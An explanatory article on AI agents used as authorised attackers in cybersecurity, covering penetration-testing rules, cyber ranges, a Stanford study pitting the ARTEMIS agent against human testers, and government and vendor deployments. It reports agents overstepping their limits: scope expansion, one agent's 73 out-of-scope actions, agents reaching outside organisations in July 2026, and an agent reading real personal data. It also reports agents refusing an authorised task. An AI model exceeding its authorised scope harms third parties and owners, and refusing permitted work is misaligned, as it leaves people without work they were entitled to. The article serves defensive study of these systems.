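# AI red teams in cybersecurity: testing defences with AI attackers, and the contained environments they run in

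## Red teams, cyber ranges and AI agents: the terms and the history

In cybersecurity, an AI red team is one or more AI agents that attack a computer system with its owner's permission, so that the owner can fix weaknesses before a real attacker exploits them. The term also commonly refers to people who probe an AI model for harmful answers, but here the AI is the attacker and the target is an ordinary computer network. Companies have begun to use such agents to attack their own systems. AI developers and government institutes run very similar agents inside simulated networks, mostly to learn what the models can do. Both groups took their vocabulary and many of their rules from the older practice of security testing by humans.

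### Scans, penetration tests and red teams

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system, and an exploit is a working way of using that flaw. A vulnerability scanner looks only for flaws. It probes each machine, compares the replies with the signatures of known weaknesses and lists the matches. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) explained in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that scanning is quick but error-prone. Scanners report many flaws that do not exist and miss those absent from their databases. They also rate each flaw separately, although several minor flaws can together be serious.

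In a penetration test, the tester tries to exploit flaws in a defined set of systems within a limited time. A successful attack proves that the flaw is real. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines the practice as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security with the tools an adversary might use.

Scarfone and colleagues divide the work into phases. During planning, testers and managers agree on the rules and goals and get written approval before anyone touches a system. In discovery, testers map the network and look for likely flaws. Then they attack. Whenever they gain a foothold, they return to discovery, since a compromised machine may lead to others they could not reach from outside. They keep records throughout and finish with a report that rates each weakness and explains how to fix it.

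Red teaming is broader than penetration testing. NIST's glossary describes a *red team* as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation, to show both what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders (the blue team). In the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a penetration test examines technical flaws, often in a single system, while a red team test covers the whole organisation, including its staff and procedures. Under that framework the defenders do not know the test is coming, so it also measures whether anyone notices the intruders and how well they respond.

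### Permission and scope

A penetration tester does much of what a criminal intruder does, but British law distinguishes them by authorisation. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The offence requires neither damage nor theft, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. Because it depends on what a person intended and knew, the offence is awkward to apply to an AI agent that exceeds its authorisation on its own.

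Permission therefore has to be specific. Its written limits, called the scope, cover which systems testers may touch, how and when, and at what point they must stop. A client can mistakenly list an address that belongs to someone else, so Scarfone and colleagues advise testers to check who owns every public address on the list before they start. Under the UK government's guidance *Vulnerability and penetration testing* (2024), a public service needs a supplier's explicit consent before it tests that supplier's software, and its agreement with outside testers should commit them to stop at once if they disrupt the service.

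Penetration tests can damage systems or make them inoperable. Scarfone and colleagues write that experienced testers can reduce that risk but never eliminate it. Their precautions include testing outside working hours and testing on a duplicate of the live system.

Financial regulators have built programmes around such rules. The Bank of England and its fellow regulators have run one, CBEST, since 2014. Specialists first study who might attack a given bank and how, and accredited testers then imitate those attackers, an approach known as threat-led testing. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* (2024), an executive at the bank being tested signs a scope document that lists the services to test, the systems beneath them and the kinds of compromise to attempt. The testers work on live systems unless law or ethics forbids it. A small control group inside the bank knows about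 the exercise and can halt it at any time. Tipping off the security staff counts as manipulating the result. The process takes nine to twelve months on average, including about fourteen weeks of penetration testing.

TIBER-EU is the European counterpart. The Digital Operational Resilience Act now requires significant banks in the EU to undergo such tests at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

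### How an AI agent carries out a test

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a task. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with systems that produce a single response to each prompt. An agent has memory, tools and a connection to an outside environment, and it continuously plans, acts and reviews the result. The scaffold is the software around the model that provides the tools, memory and working routine.

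In a typical security test, the operator gives the agent a goal, a starting point and the limits of the test. The model proposes an action, such as running a standard scanning program. The scaffold carries it out and returns the output as text, which the model uses to propose the next action, and the loop repeats. The scaffold also keeps notes, because a long attempt can produce more text than the model can take in at once. Each attempt, called a run, ends when the agent reaches its goal, gives up or runs out of time, and the agent then writes a report of what it found.

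Some scaffolds divide the work among several agents. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) compared a single attacking agent with a lead agent that could start helpers and decide how many to use. Such results depend on both the model and the scaffold, so a score reported for "the model" always partly reflects the engineering of the scaffold.

A human tester starts with some knowledge of the law and of who owns what. Written instructions and any technical barriers set an agent's scope. Agents do not always follow the instructions, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list scope expansion among the unplanned behaviours in their experiments. The usual barrier is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it.

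### Puzzles, ranges and live networks

The simplest setting for an AI attacker is a capture-the-flag task. The designers hide a piece of data, the flag, behind a vulnerability, and the agent succeeds by retrieving it. Software can score the result, every model can face the same task, and the sandbox can be small. But the task is less realistic than an attack on a real network, because the agent has one puzzle to solve, can assume that a solution exists and usually meets no defender.

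Such tasks also become less useful as models improve, because a test that every strong model passes cannot rank them. Success rates on one collection rose from 6 per cent to over 75 per cent within twenty months, according to figures cited by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, and Anthropic reported 93 per cent for its model Claude Opus 4.6 on another, Cybench. Published solutions are another problem, because an agent with internet access may look up the answer.

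A cyber range is a simulated network of machines built for attack and defence exercises. The attacker has to find a way from one machine to the next, and the operators can reset the network and start again. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on such ranges, including one called The Last Ones. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that their agent's results varied more on ranges than on puzzles. The agent captured all five flags on one commercial training network in 77 minutes, but only 52 per cent of the flags on a network of fifteen machines and 41 per cent across eight scenarios on an open-source platform. On larger professional ranges with no active defender, it took full control in every scenario tested.

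They conclude that a conventional range, where services stay unpatched and nobody reacts to the intruder, is a larger puzzle and will also stop being a useful test. Some of them work for the company that supplied the professional ranges, so they have a stake in arguing for a new kind of range, but the scores support their argument.

A live network has real users, real data and defenders. ARTEMIS, a system of several cooperating agents, worked alongside human testers on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The advantage of a live test is clearest in the ordinary carelessness it exposes. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on thirteen assessments, in which testers exploited weaknesses including passwords that staff kept in spreadsheets and helpdesks that barely checked who was calling. A simulated network has no helpdesk unless its designers add one. However,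 nobody can rerun a live test under the same conditions, because the network changes from week to week and the owner repairs the flaws that the first test found. Mistakes during a live test also affect real people.

More realistic tests are not always less safe. The owner of the systems in a live test has agreed to it and, under rules like CBEST's, a group has the power to stop it. A simulated test relies on its sandbox, and people who trust the sandbox may prepare less for an escape. Outbound access, meaning any path to other networks, either direct or through another service, can undo the sandbox's isolation. In July 2026, agents being tested reached the systems of real organisations that were not part of the exercise.

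### Testing the defences and testing the model

Organisations use AI agents, scaffolds and tools to attack their own systems and learn how strong their defences are. Developers and institutes use the same technology in capability evaluations, which measure the most that a model can do. Evaluators often switch off misuse classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests or outputs, because blocking would hide the ability they are trying to measure.

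Testing a company's defences requires different evidence from measuring an agent's ability. If an agent breaks into a company once in twenty runs, the company has a flaw to repair, even though the other nineteen runs failed. For an evaluator measuring the agent's success rate, the same result gives only a rough estimate of 5 per cent, and a more reliable one would require many more runs under identical conditions.

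A failed attack on a live network is harder for the company to interpret, because the defences may be good or the attacker may be poor. An evaluator who has checked that a range can be solved knows that a successful attack was possible.

Tests of defences and capability evaluations also differ in whether the agent should use outside information. In a test of defences, an agent that finds an employee's leaked password on the public internet has done its job, and the ECB lists searches of public sources and the dark web among the things its testers may do. In a capability evaluation, an agent that finds the solution online has spoiled the measurement. The two also differ in consent, since a company can authorise an attack on its own systems, while an evaluator can authorise one only on the range.

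### From automatic contests to language models

Machines competed at attack and defence before language models could take part. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016. Automatic systems scanned hosts, deployed patches and competed against each other on a purpose-built, isolated network, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recount. DARPA returned to the idea with the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025, in which teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software.

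Between the two contests, much of the research was on agents trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that scored well. This takes thousands of attempts, far too many for a real network, so researchers built simulators. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) reviews the main ones. Microsoft's CyberBattleSim models an intruder who is already inside a company network and moves from machine to machine. CybORG, a research platform, combines a fast, simplified simulation with a slower mode that runs on virtual machines, and it trains both attackers and defenders.

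The CAGE challenges, a series of competitions on CybORG, began with defending a single small network segment. In CAGE 4, five coordinated defenders protect a company network of several segments over 500 steps. Neither side sees everything, and the defenders can restore machines, cut off parts of the network or plant decoys.

The simulators left out most of the work of an intrusion to gain speed. The attacker picks a move from a short menu, and the simulator's rules determine whether it succeeds. In the version that Shaikh and colleagues use, the learning attacker earns 0.2 points for discovering a machine, 0.5 for scanning it and 5 for gaining a user's access. The agent does not have to interpret an error message or notice that a program behaves oddly. CyberBattleSim also simplifies the defenders' responses. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues object that skills learned on such menus do not transfer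 to real infrastructure, and that the simulated networks have tens of machines at most.

Language-model agents can type commands into real machines and act on the output, without having to choose from a fixed list of actions. They also have general knowledge of software from their training. PentestGPT, an early example, used separate modules for reasoning, writing commands and interpreting output. According to figures that Shaikh and colleagues cite, it improved task completion by 228.6 per cent over a GPT-3.5 baseline. In another study they review, language models with no special training matched or outperformed agents trained for thousands of rounds in most scenarios on a simulated network.

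The evidence is mixed. When Shaikh and colleagues used language models as attackers in CAGE 4, the models could not sustain a multi-stage campaign on their own, and the researchers had to pair them with a trained controller. The models were modest by 2026 standards, with between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, and faced the strongest published automatic defenders. The agent that took over every professional range in tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used a far stronger model and real tools, and faced no defenders. The two results are compatible, but neither shows how a strong agent would perform against human defenders on a working network.

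## AI agents and human testers on a live university network

In 2025, researchers from Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Gray Swan AI had ten professional penetration testers and several AI agents find and exploit as many vulnerabilities as they could on a working university network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first comprehensive comparison of its kind in a live environment. One version of the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, finished second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Lin had expected it to be below average, according to *AI Hackers Are Coming Dangerously Close to Beating Humans*, Slashdot's summary of a Wall Street Journal article.

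### The network, the testers and the agents

The target in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) was Stanford's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, or blocks of addresses. Seven subnets were open to the public internet, and the other five were reachable only through the university's private connection. Most machines ran Unix-type systems, but there were also a few Windows computers and many small connected devices. The university checked for vulnerabilities every month and set repair deadlines according to severity. Every tester started with an account that had a student's permissions.

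The researchers recruited the professionals by word of mouth and through security communities, and chose ten based on a questionnaire about their experience. Several had previously found critical flaws in software with more than half a million users. Each received a flat $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. They had access to the systems for four days, and the researchers counted up to ten hours of active work.

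The agents worked from the same kind of virtual machine as the humans. Lin and colleagues count five existing systems as six agents because CyAgent ran once with OpenAI's GPT-5 and once with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. CyAgent, Incalmo and MAPTA come from security research, while Codex and Claude Code are general coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

ARTEMIS is a scaffold that runs on AI models. A supervising agent plans the test and gives each sub-agent a task with instructions written for it. Before a finding goes to the researchers, a separate module checks whether it is relevant, within scope and new, and then tries to reproduce it. If the finding fails, the module returns the reasons to the supervisor. The scaffold also summarises progress and restarts with a cleared memory, which lets it work for much longer than the other agents. ARTEMIS ran at most eight sub-agents at once.

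Lin and colleagues ran two versions of the agent for 16 hours each and scored only the first ten hours. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The mixed-model version rotated its supervisor among five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. The agent's rank was based only on the first ten hours, although Desmarais (2025), reporting for Euronews, wrote that it outperformed most of the humans after 16 hours.

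### How the scoring worked

Humans and agents sent their findings to the research group, which worked with the university's IT staff to assess them and fix the flaws. The report form included a request for steps to reproduce the problem.

Each valid finding earned points for severity and complexity. A critical flaw was worth 8 severity points, a high one 5, a medium one 3, a low one 2 and an informational one 1. For complexity, the researchers rated how hard the flaw was to detect and how hard it was to exploit, each from 1 to 10, and added the two ratings. A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a fifth of the exploitation rating instead of gaining all of it. A critical flaw rated 2 for detection and 8 for exploitation was therefore worth 8 + 2 + 8 = 18 points to a tester who exploited it, and 8 + 2 − 1.6 = 8.4 points to one who only confirmed it.

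Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these rules depart from normal practice, which favours flaws that are easy to exploit. They wanted to measure skill, whereas a client would usually care more about those easy flaws. Invalid reports did not affect the score, although in a commercial test somebody has to spend time ruling them out.

Fifteen entrants submitted findings. The table shows nine of them, with the human testers under the labels that Lin and colleagues gave them.

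| Rank | Entrant | Valid / submitted | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human P1 | 13 / 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 / 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Human P2 | 8 / 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Human P4 | 13 / 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 / 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 8 | Human P8 | 4 / 4 | 29 | 24.0 | 53.0 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 / 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
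| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 / 7 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 / 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS submitted eleven reports, of which nine (82 per cent) were valid. Five of the nine flaws were critical (40 severity points), two were high (10) and two were low (4), for a total of 54 points. Ranked by number of valid findings, it would have come third, behind P1 and P4 with 13 each. Ranked by severity alone, it would have come second to P4. P1, which won on complexity, would have dropped to fourth on severity because six of its 13 findings were low and only one was critical.

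ARTEMIS comes second or third on every measure, so its second place does not depend much on the formula. But without one of its critical findings, the mixed-model version would have fallen behind P2. The paper's full list of findings also lists six critical flaws for P4, and P4's severity points on that list add up to 72, not the 64 in the ranking. With 72, P4 would have finished third, 1.4 points behind ARTEMIS.

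The GPT-5 version did much worse. It also submitted eleven reports, but four were invalid and one was a duplicate. It outscored half of the professionals, the closest by 0.2 points.

### What the other agents did

Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled while surveying the network, so none of the three found anything. CyAgent, run with either of two models, scored below every human. Codex beat two of the ten professionals but, according to Jones, stopped after 17 minutes. Codex and CyAgent mostly reported the kind of flaw that an ordinary vulnerability scanner detects.

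Some of this gap must come from the scaffold, because GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. The scaffold made little difference on Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag puzzles, where GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent of the tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent in CyAgent. Lin and colleagues attribute that small difference to chance. They argue that ARTEMIS adds no knowledge of security but helps with planning and persistence, which short puzzles barely test. That is plausible, but each set-up was run only once, so some of the difference on the live network could be chance too.

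The refusals also depended on the scaffold, as Claude Sonnet 4 refused in Claude Code but cooperated in ARTEMIS. Jones reports that the team used no special tricks to bypass the model's safeguards, and concludes that developers' claims about refusal training need more testing before release. However, the task was authorised, so a refusal would have blocked legitimate work.

### Where ARTEMIS was weaker, and where it was stronger

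False positives were the most visible weakness. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to a device with a factory-set password because the server returned a code that normally means success, but the server had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed at once. The mixed-model version submitted two invalid reports, one of a supposed high-severity flaw and one of a supposed critical flaw.

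ARTEMIS used text commands and struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten humans found a web page that gave them control of a Windows computer. ARTEMIS examined the same kind of device, reported some minor configuration errors and moved on. Its reliance on text helped with one old server, whose login page modern browsers could not open. Every human gave up on that server, but both versions of ARTEMIS reached it from the command line and got in.

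The humans and ARTEMIS followed much the same routine, but ARTEMIS could follow several leads at once. P2, for instance, noted a promising directory server and never went back to it, while ARTEMIS started on the same type of server as soon as it appeared in a scan. ARTEMIS also worked for longer. Jones writes that no human submitted anything after eight and a half hours. But the best humans were more likely to use one flaw to reach the next, while ARTEMIS tended to report a flaw and move on.

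Lin and colleagues then tested whether ARTEMIS could find flaws it had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that humans had found, at five levels of detail, with up to two hours for each attempt. It found every flaw at least once, and the researchers conclude that it has more trouble recognising a promising weakness than exploiting one. However, only eight of the 20 attempts succeeded, and more detailed hints did not always help. According to their table, ARTEMIS found the Windows flaw when told only which machine to look at but missed it with the most detailed hint.

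Other work also suggests that agents struggle to choose and follow leads. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents without a defined starting point jumped between targets and tested surface-level issues, while a human tester narrowed the search as interesting signs appeared. SC Media describes a real investigation from the same research in which an agent failed after an hour and about 500 tool calls. A human analyst then found an exposed management page and gained full access in about five minutes. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, reports that a review of 111 studies found that agents lose track of passwords, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack.

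### The price of an hour

The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost $291.47 in model fees over 16 hours, or about $18 an hour. The mixed-model version cost $944.07, or $59 an hour. Lin and colleagues compare these figures with the average salary of an American penetration tester, about $125,000 a year, or roughly $60 an hour.

The second place and the $18 hourly rate mentioned in the paper's abstract belong to different versions of the agent. The version that came second, ahead of nine professionals, cost about as much per hour as an employee's salary. The $18 version came seventh, and barely more than half of its reports were valid.

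The saving looks larger against what clients pay for human testers. Ten hours of the mixed-model version cost about $590, while professional testers typically charge $2,000 to $2,500 a day, according to Slashdot, and the study's own participants received $2,000 for about ten hours. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the $590 covers only model fees and not the engineers who built the scaffold, the staff who checked the reports or the person who watched every run.

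### Keeping a live test under control

The agents had to reach the university's real machines, and ARTEMIS could also search the web, so the test relied on permission, written limits and people for safety instead of a sealed sandbox.

The university's policy on reporting vulnerabilities gave testers legal protection and banned destructive or badly disruptive actions. An ethics board approved the study, and the professionals consented to having their screens recorded. The agents' instructions listed the permitted addresses and prohibited touching any others. The agents were to identify, but not carry out, attacks that might interrupt normal service, and to keep all their files on the assigned machine.

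During each agent's run, a member of the research team watched its actions in real time, and a member of the IT department monitored the network. The IT department had trained the watchers, who were computer science students with security experience. They were to stop a run if the agent touched any system outside the listed subnets, including other parts of the university and external cloud providers, or if it risked an outage, a locked account or permanent loss of data. They could end the agent's process, shut down its machine or cut its network connection.

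Lin and colleagues observed no out-of-scope or unsafe activity by any participant. The university fixed all the reported flaws before publication. The researchers released the ARTEMIS code, arguing that attackers could build such tools anyway and that defenders lacked an open one.

Jones writes that ARTEMIS worked for ten hours "without human oversight". No human chose its targets or helped with its attacks, but someone watched it throughout and could stop it at any time. Its clean record is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave unattended.

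### Does AI beat human testers?

The study shows that an agent built from 2025 models could independently find serious flaws in a large, maintained network. It is much weaker evidence that AI beats human testers in general.

Ten people took part and each version of ARTEMIS ran once, numbers that Lin and colleagues acknowledge are too small for proper statistical tests. The professionals' scores ranged from 25.4 to 111.4 points, so ARTEMIS could easily have placed first or fifth against a different ten. P1 also had a head start, having studied the public part of the network before the timed session.

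Ten hours is short for a penetration test, since most last one to two weeks. The scores don't show whether a longer test would favour humans, who were better at building on a first success, or an agent that does not tire.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that would normally have been blocked. Neither the human testers nor the agents had to avoid detection, which is a large part of a red team's work. An agent that runs several scans at once might be easy to notice. The result therefore does not quite support Jones's conclusion that agents "are already capable of causing real-world harm" on a hardened network, since a successful attack requires more than finding a way in with the defenders' permission. Gray Swan, where Jones works, sells automated AI red teaming, and the article ends with an offer of a demonstration.

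The researchers also analysed P2's session and used it to design a second version of the ARTEMIS scaffold, so the human testing and the agent's design were not entirely separate. The researchers do not specify which runs used that version. If the mixed-model run did, the agent had benefited from a strong tester's experience on the same network.

The ranking also compares individual testers, while clients often want to find as many flaws as possible. Together the ten professionals found 49 distinct flaws, most of which only one or two people had noticed. The mixed-model version of the agent found nine. An organisation choosing between one person and one agent might reasonably pick the agent, but the small overlap in findings better supports using several testers of both kinds.

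### Later comparisons

The models in the study are now well behind newer ones. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network the UK AI Security Institute had built in December 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the Stanford comparison on a live network with models of that strength. The other comparisons of people and agents come from competitions, practice applications and test networks.

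AI agents came close to the top in 2025 competitions but did not reach it. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports that *PentestGPT*'s successor, running Claude Opus 4.1, solved 10 of 13 new machines in a season on the training platform Hack The Box and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. The three it failed to solve were harder machines. In a November 2025 contest on the same platform, the best teams with AI worked three to four times faster than the best teams without it. But *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that only one team, a human one, solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

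Between May and August 2026, NetSPI and Synack compared 22 agent set-ups with human testers on five web applications with lists of known flaws. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI pentesting agents still lag behind human experts* that the best model found 44 per cent of the flaws, while entry-level testers found 49 per cent. In one test an agent produced 87 findings against a list of 32 known issues, which left at least 55 for somebody to check. Both companies sell testing led by humans, so they have an interest in this result, and agents got no credit for discovering flaws that weren't on the lists. Still, the five-point gap is small, and on every application a human with an agent found more than either alone.

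*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the Stanford study. The researchers gave 40 testers eight hours each on identical copies of a test network. Half could use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, and the other half could not use any language model. The researchers also ran Claude Code with the same model once on its own. They scored findings with the same severity weights as Lin and colleagues, but gave no points for complexity.

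The lone agent scored 76, compared with averages of 26.75 for the unaided testers and 65.95 for those with AI. The best score, 158, came from a person working without AI. All 22 of the agent's findings were in the outer part of the network, the only part directly reachable from outside. The agent never got into an internal machine, whereas 13 of the 20 testers with AI and three of the 20 without it did. An agent can thus score well by finding many flaws in the outer network, and the total score doesn't show how far in it got.

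Staying within scope was a bigger problem than at Stanford. The lone agent took 73 actions against systems outside its scope. Of the 20 testers with AI, 15 went out of scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, and 85 per cent wanted humans to stay involved even if AI could do all the technical work. Their most common reason was to control risk and keep the test within its limits.

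## Organisations that test their own systems with AI agents

Organisations test their own systems with AI agents so that they can fix the weaknesses the agents find. In the Stanford study, which compared testers, the repairs to the university's network were a by-product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which mostly tests other people's models, used AI agents to test the cloud platform where its own researchers work.

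### The Institute's cloud platform

An organisation that uses cloud computing rents machines and storage from a provider such as Amazon and chooses settings that determine who can read or change what. A cloud misconfiguration is a setting, or a combination of settings, that allows something the owner did not intend, such as letting anyone on the internet open a storage folder. These mistakes are easy to miss because the provider's software may be working perfectly and each setting may look reasonable on its own.

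AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for misconfigurations by the Institute's engineering, security and cyber teams. The teams used AI agents to attack a staging copy of the Institute's platform, a separate version for trying out changes. The copy held no real data and no researchers depended on it, so an agent that broke something would harm nobody. It had the same defences as the working version, and flaws in one also applied to the other.

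The teams assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine, which is roughly the position of an intruder with a stolen login. The attacker's goals were to gain wider permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. The teams tried three methods:

- A commercial coding agent read the platform's private source code and reported possible flaws. AISI's engineers define the cloud set-up in code, so a model can find some misconfigurations without touching a running machine.
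- An autonomous agent worked inside the staging copy and tried to read information that a researcher should not see. The teams built it with Inspect, AISI's open-source software for evaluating models.
- A security researcher directed a model, approved each action before it ran and followed the best leads by hand while the model kept surveying the system.

Reading the code produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical", but many of them were wrong or exaggerated. An engineer who knew the code found that some described deliberate design choices and others described flaws that a safeguard elsewhere already blocked. The teams sometimes had a second model filter the reports, and engineers then checked the remaining ones against the code and the running system. This method took the least effort to start but the most human time overall, much of it from the most experienced engineers.

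The autonomous agent and the researcher working with a model both found a serious flaw that nobody at AISI knew about. By combining five steps, an ordinary user could reach other users' data and workloads without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the flaw, along with other weaknesses in access control and the software supply chain.

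One model found the five-step route for less than £150 in model fees, and the whole project used less than £1,000. These sums exclude staff pay, which would be more than £1,000 for even one engineer working for two weeks. AISI doesn't report staff hours, the total number of reports or the share that were false, so outsiders can't work out how much each confirmed flaw cost to find.

AISI does not name the models either. It reports that every model found something worth fixing and concludes that almost any recent model would help a defender. That is encouraging for organisations without access to the strongest models, but outsiders cannot check how weak the weakest model tested was.

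The exercise also tested alerting systems. A basic commercial system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials and unexpected network traffic. The Stanford study had not established whether ordinary defences would detect an agent, and AISI's results suggest that basic ones may not.

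### Scanning the government's code

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the UK's science and technology department, ran a larger but shallower exercise with AISI's help. Its paper *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons in which staff from nine government organisations used AI to look for flaws in the public code repositories where departments publish their software.

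The British government publishes new code by default, so attackers can study it too. Departments had reviewed this code before publishing it, so they could share it with AI companies with little further checking. The participants read code rather than attacking running systems, so this was not a red team test in the usual sense.

The organisers let each team build its own tools. One team passed every repository through six AI agents in sequence, each challenging the previous one's conclusions. In one case, an agent lowered the severity of a finding after discovering a backup mechanism. A team member still checked every line. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then had models treat the output as leads, combine separate flaws into possible attack routes and judge whether each route was viable. A third turned an earlier audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions so different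 staff would run the same checks.

The teams recorded 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, excluding salaries. The worst included a flaw in the automated processes behind an important digital service. An outsider could have run their own code there and perhaps stolen credentials or tampered with the service's software. Departments fixed every critical weakness, and the Centre saw no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

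Departments already knew about some of the flaws counted in the total and had other protections in place. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reported that the government had "discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities", but the Centre claims only that departments patched the critical and high-risk issues they judged exploitable.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre agrees with AISI that the choice of model matters less than how people use it. It got its best results by giving models small, well-defined jobs within a larger process. Similarly, in the earlier ARTEMIS work at Stanford, one model's score depended heavily on its scaffold.

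A second pilot brought in more departments and was to include private code. In October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the two pilots had helped "find and address" 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 repositories across 18 departments, about 2.5 per repository (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A Cabinet Office press release from the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), more cautiously calls them "potential" vulnerabilities. Neither source breaks them down by severity. The government is now extending the programme, which *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) calls Project Dromos.

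Many flaws probably remain to be found. *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, November 2026) reported that one researcher had found more than 100 serious flaws.

### Red teaming as a subscription

AISI and the Coordination Centre ran projects with an end date, but security companies now sell agents that attack a customer's systems indefinitely. The cloud security company Wiz (2026) released its product, Red Agent, in public preview in April 2026.

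Red Agent attacks web applications and APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. One component maps a customer's interfaces, including forgotten ones. Another works out what each interface is meant to do, tries to make it do something else, and uses each rejected request to choose the next one. The agent can therefore look for logic mistakes that no scanner's database would list because they are in an application only one company uses.

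All the published figures come from the vendor, Wiz. *Introducing the Red Agent POV Series* reports that in one month the agent produced more than 17,000 findings across about 1,000 customer environments, or roughly 17 each. Wiz describes the findings as unique, which should rule out duplicates, and rates about a third of them (more than 5,500) as high or critical. Broken access control, where a system lets people see or do things they should not, accounted for 54 per cent.

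Wiz does not report how many findings customers rejected as wrong or trivial, or how many they fixed. It also describes the 5,500 serious findings as validated, multi-step attack chains, but the breakdown includes factory-set passwords and exposed keys, many of which would need only one step to exploit.

When the product left preview, Wiz added that 70 per cent of the organisations using it had found a high or critical vulnerability they hadn't known about. The head of product security at Vend, a customer, says it caught serious flaws that conventional tests and a bug bounty programme (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) had missed. This testimony is useful, but it comes from a customer Wiz chose to quote.

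Amazon's cloud division sells a comparable product, AWS Security Agent, at a standard price of $50 per hour of agent work. One agent running nonstop would cost about $36,000 a month, so "continuous" testing can become expensive unless the customer limits what the agent does.

### From scope to retest

A test begins when somebody decides what the agent may attack and what access it gets. AISI confined its agents to the staging copy and gave them an ordinary researcher's permissions. Red Agent compiles its own list of targets from an up-to-date inventory of the customer's cloud, and Wiz advertises that customers don't have to choose targets in advance. The agent can test a forgotten server that no employee would have listed, but automatic discovery could skip the usual check of who owns each target.

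The agent collects suspected flaws, which it or a person must then confirm. Confirming a flaw without damage means doing just enough to prove that an attack works, such as reading only a dummy record that the owner planted. In one of Wiz's own examples, its Red Agent gained access to thousands of members' records on a community platform, and in another it extracted real names and addresses through a company's chatbot. Wiz describes the agent's attacks as safe and reports no disruption in either case, but a few records would have been enough to prove that the attacks worked, and reading personal data is a kind of harm even if nothing stops working.

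Red Agent then ranks the flaws by linking each one to the machines, permissions and databases behind it, so that a flaw leading to customer data ranks above one leading nowhere. AISI's experience shows that a model's own severity label is a poor guide, because a flaw that looks critical in the code may be harmless in the running system. The customer has to make the repair, and a second Wiz product, Green Agent, identifies who is responsible for the faulty system and suggests a fix.

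Finally, the tester repeats the attack to check that the repair works and has not opened another route. Neither British case study describes a retest, though AISI plans to repeat its exercise as models improve. A continuous service could retest at its next scan with little extra effort. Wiz could then easily publish the share of flaws that were gone by that scan, which would be a better measure of customers' security than the 17,000 figure.

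### When repairs fall behind

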